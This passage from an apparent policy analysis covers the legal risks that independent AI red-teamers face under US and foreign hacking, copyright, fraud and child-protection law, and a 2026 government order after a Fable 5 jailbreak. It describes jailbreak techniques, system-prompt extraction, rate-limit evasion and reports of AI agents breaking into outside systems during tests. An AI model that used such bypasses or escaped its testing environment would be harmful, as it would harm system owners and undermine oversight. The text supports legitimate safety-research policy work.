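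The policy also rules out charges based only on breaking the terms of a public website or online service. In "exceeds authorized access" cases, prosecutors need a barrier created by code or configuration, such as separate user accounts. The barrier does not have to work well. According to the policy, many illegal break-ins succeed because a technical defense failed, so a prosecutor might treat an easily fooled AI filter as evidence that the tester knew she was not welcome.

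Researchers cannot enforce the Justice Department's policy in court, because it states that it creates no legal rights. A future administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors. An AI company can still sue a tester under the CFAA, whatever the department thinks of her motives, and only the company can remove that risk, by promising not to sue. States also have their own anti-hacking laws.

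The definition of research is also limited because it refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability." HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who test their systems, raised this with the department in April 2024. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* pointed out that AI testers also look for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women has a serious fault, but an attacker cannot use that fault to break in. HackerOne asked the department to protect such testing explicitly, while leaving extortion and the removal of large amounts of data open to prosecution.

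The department responded by encouraging this testing. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri said in 2024 that AI red teaming would be essential to the "integrity and safety of AI systems," which HackerOne (2024) reported with approval. She also announced that the department was revising its 2017 guide for organizations that invite reports of security flaws, so that it would cover AI. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the revision was still under way. The guide is useful to companies that want outside testing, but it does not govern prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge.

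In October 2025, HackerOne told the White House's science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the charging policy still did not explicitly cover such research. In January 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reported that HackerOne was inviting companies to make their own voluntary promise in the absence of further guidance. The published charging policy is still dated May 2022.

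The policy leaves a gap, but a narrower one than it first appears. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias through her own account already benefits from the policy's rule on terms of service, which applies to everyone, not only security researchers. She needs the protection for good-faith research mainly if she crosses a technical barrier or continues after a ban. Still, a university lawyer may hesitate to approve a project based on a policy that never mentions that kind of work. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the older legal risks, including those under the CFAA, as better understood than before and in some ways considerably reduced, though not gone.

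### When an AI agent does the hacking

By autumn 2026, much of the argument over the CFAA was about AI companies as possible defendants. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed or confirmed that their models got into outside systems during tests. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had brought criminal charges. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

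Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment with a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his testimony alongside the opposing view of Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. The law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI asked its models to break into anything.

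Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance, told Johnson that this defense gets weaker with each incident, since only the first company could say it did not know what its models might do. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Nelson but also reports that some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden.

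The tiger comparison makes a good case for holding careless companies responsible, but not for calling them hackers. A tiger owner who forgets the lock is negligent, whereas the CFAA's main rule covers people who intend to get in. Knowing that a model might escape is also different from intending it to. Negligence lawsuits would fit these incidents better. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) argues for making the companies pay and cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's opposition to exempting them from liability.

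Congress could change the CFAA instead. Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. According to Mills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators."

Researchers have a stake in how Congress defines that phrase, because many of them run agents too. A graduate student might give an open-weight model a set of hacking exercises on a university computer that she believes is offline. If she has misconfigured it and the model attacks a real company, the need to prove intent now protects her just as it protects OpenAI. A law that punished any operator who knew that agents sometimes escape would remove that protection from both of them. She could hardly claim not to have known, since the incidents have been widely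 reported, and she would have far less money than OpenAI for lawyers and secure equipment.

Congress could hold the companies accountable without this effect. It could require proof that an operator ignored a specific, serious risk, or exempt researchers who took reasonable precautions and promptly reported an escape. Small laboratories should still bear some responsibility, because a victim suffers the same harm no matter who ran the agent. But a researcher who expects prosecution for an honest mistake has a strong reason to hide it, and other laboratories would then be slower to learn how the agent got out.

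### Countries that protect researchers by statute

Belgium has gone further than the US policy by putting protection into law. Since 2023, a person may look for vulnerabilities in an organization's systems without its permission if she does not intend to cause harm, does only what is necessary, and quickly reports what she finds to the organization and the national cybersecurity agency. She needs the agency's consent to publish.

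Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It protects people whose sole aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them, and who seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must promptly report any flaw they find, keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete that data within ten days of the flaw being fixed. The exemption does not cover disrupting a service, installing malware or tricking people into giving up passwords.

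A tester in either country can rely on these rules in court, but an American can't rely on the Justice Department's policy there. In exchange, the tester must follow strict reporting rules, and in Belgium she gives up some control over when the public learns of a flaw. Neither law settles the problem HackerOne raised, because both concern vulnerabilities, and a court may not consider a chatbot's racist answer to be one. The laws also can't protect her from a lawsuit in California if the model she tests runs there.

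Other governments have moved more slowly. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to protect security researchers in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. The Dutch approach is closer to the American one. Researchers in the Netherlands rely on guidelines under which prosecutors consider whether a hacker acted in the public interest and did no more than necessary.

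The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access programs or data without authority, whatever the reason, and includes no defense for good-faith research. Security companies have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said that the government was working on a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within agreed safeguards. How much this would help AI testers will depend largely on whether the wording covers harmful answers as well as break-ins. Until Parliament enacts such a defense, a British tester without the company's permission has to rely on prosecutors deciding that charging her would not be in the public interest.

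## Which other laws can a safety test break?

US copyright law probably does not forbid ordinary jailbreaking. Fraud law can apply to a tester who deceives a company to get something valuable, and a test can also be a crime if it produces an illegal image of a child. A company's permission removes most of the risk under copyright and fraud law, but it is no defense for making such an image.

### A copyright law about locks

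Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to give copyright owners more protection online. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the section generally forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's permission. A measure controls access if people normally have to supply something the owner has authorized, such as a password, to reach the work.

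Software is copyrighted too, so the law covers much more than films and music. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) gives the example of a broken MRI scanner. Breaking the digital lock on its software can be illegal even for an owner who only wants to repair the scanner.

A copyright owner who wins a lawsuit can collect $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses. If a court counted each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the minimum award would be $200,000. Deliberate circumvention for profit is also a crime.

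The law has permanent exemptions, including some for encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within the next three years. Opponents can respond, and the Register consults NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Each temporary exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

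One temporary exemption already protects good-faith security research, but only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the system's owner. The Librarian of Congress cannot lift a separate ban on supplying circumvention tools, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). A researcher may therefore be allowed to bypass an access control but not to give colleagues the program used to do it.

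### The petition on AI research

For the 2024 round of exemptions, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study the models' biases. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security testing, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual images and copies of protected artwork. They worried that the security exemption would not apply to this work, since a model that discriminates by race may have no security flaw. A group of academics, including several of Longpre's co-authors on the 2024 safe harbor proposal, supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also sent letters about the value of such research.

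The opponents were an association of app makers, two organizations that manage the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. The disc organizations pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, so a broad exemption for AI systems might let people break the copy protection on films. The opponents' stronger objection was that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break. The obstacle was the companies' terms of service, and the Copyright Office can't release anyone from a contract.

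The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted this objection and recommended refusing the petition. She limited her analysis to generative models that run on a company's servers, because the supporters' evidence was about those. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* says the research is valuable and probably does not infringe copyright, but concludes that Section 1201 was not what hindered it. The Librarian adopted the recommendation in October 2024.

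Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201." She suggested that Congress or other agencies might want to act, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*.

### Why a jailbreak does not break a lock

The researchers had named three barriers: account requirements, rate limits and safeguards against harmful answers. The U.S. Copyright Office counts an account login as an access control because the user has to enter a password or a key. But most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission. A banned tester who opens a new account also gets a valid password, so under those rulings she has not circumvented the login.

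That conclusion applies only to Section 1201, and opening a new account after a clear ban remains risky under the CFAA.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time. A customer who reaches the limit only has to wait, without providing a password or anything else. Some testers use programs that pause for longer each time they get an error, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to do this. Others send requests from changing network addresses. The Copyright Office thought this probably was not circumvention either, though it had little evidence.

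The office's reasoning about safeguards matters most to red teamers. It considered filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions that companies add to prompts, and training that teaches a model to refuse. None of these requires a key. A customer can get an answer with "a near infinite variety of prompts," and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. In one study the office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even though the researchers had not tried to get around them.

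This argument applies however strong the safeguards are. Someone who breaks even a weak padlock has still broken in, but an AI filter is more like a shop assistant who refuses to answer certain questions. A customer who rewords a question may get an answer she was not supposed to have, but she has not broken into anything.

The office was less sure about adversarial suffixes, which are strings of seemingly random text that make a model more likely to comply. It considered them the closest thing in the evidence to traditional circumvention, but doubted that they disable a model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. It also saw several problems with a claim based on fine-tuning, in which a customer gives a model extra training. One study found that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which makes it hard to call the original training an effective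 lock.

NTIA agreed with most of this but supported an exemption. In its view, a tester circumvents an access control if she uses a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the company's hidden instructions to the model. This case is stronger than one about an ordinary jailbreak, as it is under the CFAA. But Section 1201 describes an access control as a measure that lets people in when they supply the right information or follow the right process. Customers usually have no authorized way to read the system prompt, so it is hard to say what information or process the tester bypassed.

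### The missing evidence

The U.S. Copyright Office also found no evidence that Section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. The Hacking Policy Council cited a jailbreak study in which researchers had tested Baidu's chatbot Ernie only on a small scale because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The Office accepted that the suspensions had limited the study, but the researchers had not said they feared a copyright claim. In another example, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly suspended finished his project by opening new accounts, and nothing showed that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

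NTIA gave more weight to researchers' general statements that the law discouraged them. Perlmutter considered these too vague without an example of an abandoned project. She also warned that an exemption could do harm by implying that Section 1201 covered similar testing outside it.

Even with better evidence, the researchers would have had trouble getting the exemption NTIA wanted. That exemption would have protected people who tested a company's servers without permission, whereas earlier exemptions covered lawfully obtained devices and works. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about protecting such testing, partly because running large models costs money. If people could send large numbers of unwanted requests, companies might find it harder to offer free or cheap access to others.

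### A partial win for testers

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the office to confirm that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201, and the office largely did. Harley Geiger, who had testified for the council, and Tanvi Chopra then wrote for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that AI red teamers had "cause to celebrate." A researcher who receives a legal threat over a jailbreak prompt can now cite the government's analysis in reply.

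An exemption would have been more reliable, as a binding regulation. The Copyright Office wrote only that Section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the methods described to it, but a judge who heard different evidence could disagree. AI companies can still sue, since private copyright owners enforce much of this law. However, a company would have to persuade the court that the Copyright Office had misunderstood the statute, which makes a lawsuit much less attractive.

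The office's reasoning does not protect a tester who breaks into an account system, for instance by using a hidden flaw to bypass the login. It also leaves unclear whether people who study AI on their own devices are protected. Suppose a researcher buys a home camera and decrypts its face-recognition model to find out whether it makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. Decryption is one of the acts that Section 1201 names. The security exemption could protect her if she were looking for a way to hack the camera, but it may not cover a study of bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also considers decryption for non-security research a remaining risk.

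NTIA had asked the office to close part of this gap by reading the words "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include biased or discriminatory outputs. The office declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption.

An open-weight model avoids the problem if its developer publishes the weights without encryption, because researchers then have no lock to break.

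### The proceeding under way in 2026

In 2024, the Copyright Office invited AI researchers to return with better evidence in the next round. That round opened on June 9, 2026, and petitions were due on August 24. In a notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28, the office said the Register intended to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for good-faith security research is therefore likely to continue until October 2030.

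The office had received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted the proposals into ten classes. Gayed describes six: captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart TVs, two classes on video games, and repair. None of these would protect AI safety research. His article does not describe the other four, so one of them might.

Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, with hearings in the spring. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, testers will have to wait for the following round, three years later, and an exemption could not take effect before October 2030. Red teamers who use prompts on commercial models would lose little by waiting, since the office already doubts that Section 1201 applies to them. The delay would matter more to someone who wants to decrypt a model inside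 a device.

The October notice did help some academics. Researchers at nonprofit universities can already break the locks on books and films to analyze them in bulk, under exemptions for text and data mining. After publishers raised concerns about these exemptions, the office confirmed that the researchers may also break locks to build datasets for training AI models, within the exemptions' other limits.

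### Feeding a system false information

Anti-fraud laws can apply to tests that don't break any technical lock. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, by Madelyne Xiao, Andrew Sellars and Sarah Scheffler, grew out of the authors' plan to test commercial systems that check people's ages online. Participants would have put on simple disguises and shown the systems various ID cards. The researchers addressed their concerns about the CFAA by designing the study to avoid unauthorized access to any computer, but they would still have given companies false information.

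The broadest federal law of this kind forbids wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove an important deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a plan that would have cost the victim money or property if it had worked. Courts readily treat internet traffic as interstate, so a case against a researcher would mostly be argued over intent and property.

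Many AI tests involve some deception. In the "grandma" jailbreak, a user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden instructions as a bedtime story. Some researchers open accounts under false names to see how a system treats different kinds of people, or plant misleading data to see whether a model learns from it. Whether such deception could be fraud depends heavily on what the researcher gains from it.

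A tester could be prosecuted even if she made no money. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a case about a journalist who leaked forthcoming articles to investors, the Supreme Court held that confidential business information can be property. A prosecutor could use that decision against a tester who tricked a model into revealing company secrets. The argument would be much weaker if she had only gotten the model to write a scam email, because the company would have lost no secret and she would have paid for the service.

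A researcher who opens 50 free accounts under invented names to avoid paying for 50,000 requests faces more legal risk. She has lied to the company itself and received computing time that it normally sells. A prosecutor might decline to charge her because her purpose is scientific, but the company has still lost something of value.

Courts have sometimes protected people who lied to expose wrongdoing. After journalists from the ABC television network secretly filmed an eye clinic, a federal appeals court rejected the clinic's fraud claim, partly because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. An AI tester could make the same argument if she found a company hiding a dangerous flaw. The argument would be less convincing if she found nothing wrong and kept the company's confidential data anyway.

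She might also argue that she deceived only a machine, but prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz with wire fraud in a similar situation. Swartz had downloaded large numbers of academic articles from the JSTOR database through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network, and they charged him partly because he had changed his computer's network addresses to avoid being blocked. He died in 2013 before his trial, so no jury decided whether this was fraud.

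The age-verification study raised a further problem because separate laws cover false identity documents. A researcher needs a convincing fake to test whether a system can detect one, but a more convincing fake is more likely to be illegal. Xiao and colleagues suggest learning from film prop makers. For example, a card with a blank back may work on camera but be useless anywhere else. Such a card lowers the legal risk but does not remove it, because courts disagree about whether a fake has to be convincing to be illegal.

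For other research, they recommend getting the company's permission where possible, using no more deception than the study needs, and paying the normal price for any paid service. They also suggest testing an isolated copy of the system, so that researchers learn only whether they would have gained access and can't obtain anything valuable. These precautions are sensible, but they suit some studies better than others. An outsider can't build an isolated copy of a commercial chatbot, and a company that gives permission may try to influence the research.

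The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith security research applies to the CFAA, so researchers could still face fraud charges. Xiao and colleagues worry that officials could use such charges against research they dislike. For example, a state that requires websites to check visitors' ages might charge researchers who show that the checks don't work. This concern is not evidence that prosecutors are charging AI testers with fraud. A tester who uses her own name, pays for her account and asks a model to role-play has little reason to expect a fraud charge.

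### When the test result is illegal

Some tests can break the law because of what the model produces. One of the most important questions about an image generator is whether it will make sexual images of children. The most direct way to find out is to ask it for one, but if the model produces it, the tester may have committed a serious crime.

US federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, or if it is a picture altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. Another law covers obscene images of children who don't exist. None of these laws has a general exception for safety testing. A person charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may help someone who comes across an image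 by accident, but not a red teamer who deliberately generates hundreds to measure how often a safeguard fails.

The US Constitution may limit some charges. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on a Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. But the judge let charges of producing and distributing such images go forward, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling offers little protection to a tester, because her work consists of producing the images.

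A company can authorize access to its computers and waive its own right to sue, but it can't waive a criminal law that protects children. Hiring the tester would not solve the problem, because the company's own staff face it too. An exemption from Section 1201 would not have helped either, although the Hacking Policy Council used testing involving synthetic child abuse material as an example of what it wanted to protect.

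Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. If a model readily makes sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, it may be able to combine the two. But a developer may have trained the model to refuse that combination, and the indirect test can't show whether this safeguard works. Investigators can also study demand without generating anything, as AI Forensics did with apps that recorded users' requests and returned only an error message.

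British law has posed a similar obstacle because it also criminalizes making indecent computer-generated images that look like photographs of children. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to legally test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

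Under this approach, the state grants permission and can require testers to store the images securely and protect the staff who have to look at them. But it helps only the people ministers choose. An independent researcher who suspects a newly released model is dangerous would have to take her concern to an authorized organization and hope it had time to investigate.

US Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have proposed a narrower protection in their PROACTIV AI Data Act. It would encourage developers to search their training data for known child sexual abuse material, and would limit the liability of those who follow approved practices. Removing such images could make a model less likely to produce new ones. But the bill is about existing images in datasets, so it would not permit a red teamer to generate new ones in a test.

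## How do government rules for AI developers affect outside researchers?

Most of the new AI rules in the United States apply to the companies that build the largest models, not to outside researchers. The rules can still affect researchers, because a company under government pressure may make its misuse filters stricter for everyone. This is only a plausible guess for the new state laws, but in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and one of them came back with a filter that blocked more harmless requests.

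### Ten state bills

Disclose.io, a project that encourages organizations to publish rules for people who report security flaws, reviewed ten bills on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) in seven states. Four of the bills, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, had become law by the time Disclose.io published *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) on August 24. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Connecticut's rules for frontier developers have applied since October. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

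The bills require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Some also require audits. The New York and Massachusetts bills would cover only companies with about $500 million or more in annual revenue, so they would not apply to university laboratories.

None of the ten bills creates an offense for researchers, makes them liable for anything, or gives them a safe harbor. California's law requires the state's emergency services office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so a researcher can report one to someone besides the company. An ordinary jailbreak would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

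### From mass casualties to one user's account

The bills concern disasters. Michigan's bill and one of the two from Illinois apply to risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California and the states that borrowed its wording use 50 deaths or serious injuries and the same dollar amount. New Jersey's threshold is 25 deaths, and its bill doesn't mention cyberattacks. No authorized security test comes close to causing that much harm, and disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the bills don't concern ordinary vulnerability research.

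One concern is how companies will comply. A developer has to write down how it will reduce the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Because it must act before an attack happens, it looks for abilities that could in theory contribute to one, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and then filters for requests that use them. When a request could come from either an attacker or a defender, the written duty, and perhaps the prospect of an auditor's questions, gives the company another reason to refuse. A security tester checking a client's server may therefore be refused partly because of a law about mass casualties.

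Disclose.io labels this effect on researchers an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused hacking requests before anyone drafted the bills. The inference is plausible but would be hard to confirm. Comparing refusals before and after California's law took effect would not isolate the law's effect, because companies also released more capable models during 2026 and had their own reasons to tighten filters.

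The strength of this incentive depends on each bill's wording. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester who has the client's signed permission. California's covers attacks by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." That excludes tests in which a person directs the model step by step, but it could include an authorized test that an automated scanner runs overnight.

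The California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. A developer could rely on this exclusion when its model explains a published flaw, but probably not when the model finds a new one.

### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. If a hospital hires a tester to attack its own server and she asks a commercial model for help, her test is not a cyberattack under this law because the hospital has given permission. The developer therefore doesn't have to plan for it as a catastrophic risk.

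The definition removes one legal reason for blocking the researcher, but the developer can still refuse her request or close her account. A safe harbor of the kind disclose.io proposes would give her some protection by forbidding the developer to treat her test as misuse.

The definition also depends on whether the user has permission, which the company usually can't check. The hospital's permission is in a contract that the filter can't access, and Campbell's study of student defenders suggests that mentioning the permission in the prompt might not help. Connecticut's wording would help more if companies could verify a user's permission.

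The rules do less for a researcher who tests the model itself without the developer's consent. If she only gets a forbidden answer, she probably hasn't impaired any data or system, so her jailbreak falls outside the rules' definition. The developer's terms of service may still forbid it.

Disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's wording and add a sentence saying that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. The bills don't require such restrictions now, but the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers questions about hacking. The change would be easy to make and wouldn't weaken the bills' main purpose. A company could still have its model refuse such questions for its own reasons.

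### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models also worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

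The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. An outside evaluator who started on Fable 5's release date had less than four days to test it.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order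 was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written these powers for models that the public uses online.

Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5 to get help with hacking, and they thought Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ..." as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

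People close to Anthropic described the same day differently. One told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Another denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

Albergotti also reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this during their talks about the jailbreak. Wong's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified. If the government had stronger evidence than Amazon's research, outsiders cannot judge it.

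Anthropic's own statements help explain the government's alarm. For months, the company had warned that models like Mythos were too good at hacking for general release, and it presented Fable 5's safeguards as the reason the public could use that model. An official who believed those warnings had grounds to treat any bypass of those safeguards as urgent.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

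Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who co-wrote the international standards for reporting security flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers got the model to do ordinary defensive work on flawed code, then turned the results, partly by hand, into programs that test the repairs. She argues that trying to remove this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

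In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes, Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the research, so others could not check her account.

Anthropic's later tests support most of it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

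Anthropic conceded that the technique had bypassed a safeguard. But the researchers had only gotten through requests in what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. The government was right that a bypass existed, but the public evidence suggests that it gave attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the letter had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 within days. The signers, all security leaders, argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it."

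Defenders did have something to lose, since Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The letter is good evidence that security professionals objected to the order, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her fellow signers had not read the research.

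On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

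In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense. She adds that every American developer is now under pressure to block too much, to avoid being the next to receive such an order. Disclose.io can only infer that state laws will lead to stricter filters, but Anthropic has described how this order led to a stricter filter.

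### Is there now a reason not to report a flaw?

Researchers who report a jailbreak usually expect the company to fix it. Since June, they also have to consider that their report could cause everyone, including them, to lose access to the model, or lead to a filter that blocks their next study. Researchers without US citizenship have more to worry about, because the order named foreign nationals.

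There were also social consequences. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat." Someone who only gives a technical opinion on another person's finding may therefore end up in a political fight.

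There is no sign that anyone punished the Amazon researchers. They reported the flaw to Anthropic first, which is normal practice in security research, and the order came only after their chief executive had spoken to a cabinet member. Few outside testers can reach someone that senior. If Sacks's account is right, a company can avoid such an order by fixing a reported flaw quickly, so researchers may now get faster answers. Keeping quiet about a flaw would not protect access for long if an attacker found and used it.

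Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. It is also drafting a common severity score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed score depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

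The Amazon finding would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things, and probably on ease of use, because the researchers had to do some of the work by hand. Anthropic proposed these criteria after a dispute in which they would have helped its case, but they are sensible. The criteria would reassure researchers more if the government adopted them too, because testers could then estimate how officials would react to their reports.

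Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one to the company can expect officials to hear of it, whether or not she wants them to.

The episode is a poor reason to keep a serious flaw secret, because silence could do great harm. It is a somewhat better reason to hesitate before reporting a minor flaw, such as a small gap in a filter, because the report does less good and the June order showed that the government may treat a small gap as a large one. But if many researchers withheld minor reports, companies would lose information that can help them spot a larger weakness.

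Export controls have interfered with security research before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries to coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that were broad enough to cover vulnerability reporting. After years of negotiation, a US expert group that included Moussouris won exemptions for defensive work.

Researchers have difficulty assessing the rules that followed the June 2 executive order because the rules are secret. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework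 is voluntary in name only. Researchers can't look up which kinds of jailbreak might lead the government to delay or withdraw a model.

### Government monitoring of open-weight models

The Commerce Department's order took two commercial models offline in one evening. The order could not have done this to an open-weight model, because copies would already have been on other people's computers. Any government that wants to limit such a model has to act before the model is released or restrict the places that distribute it.

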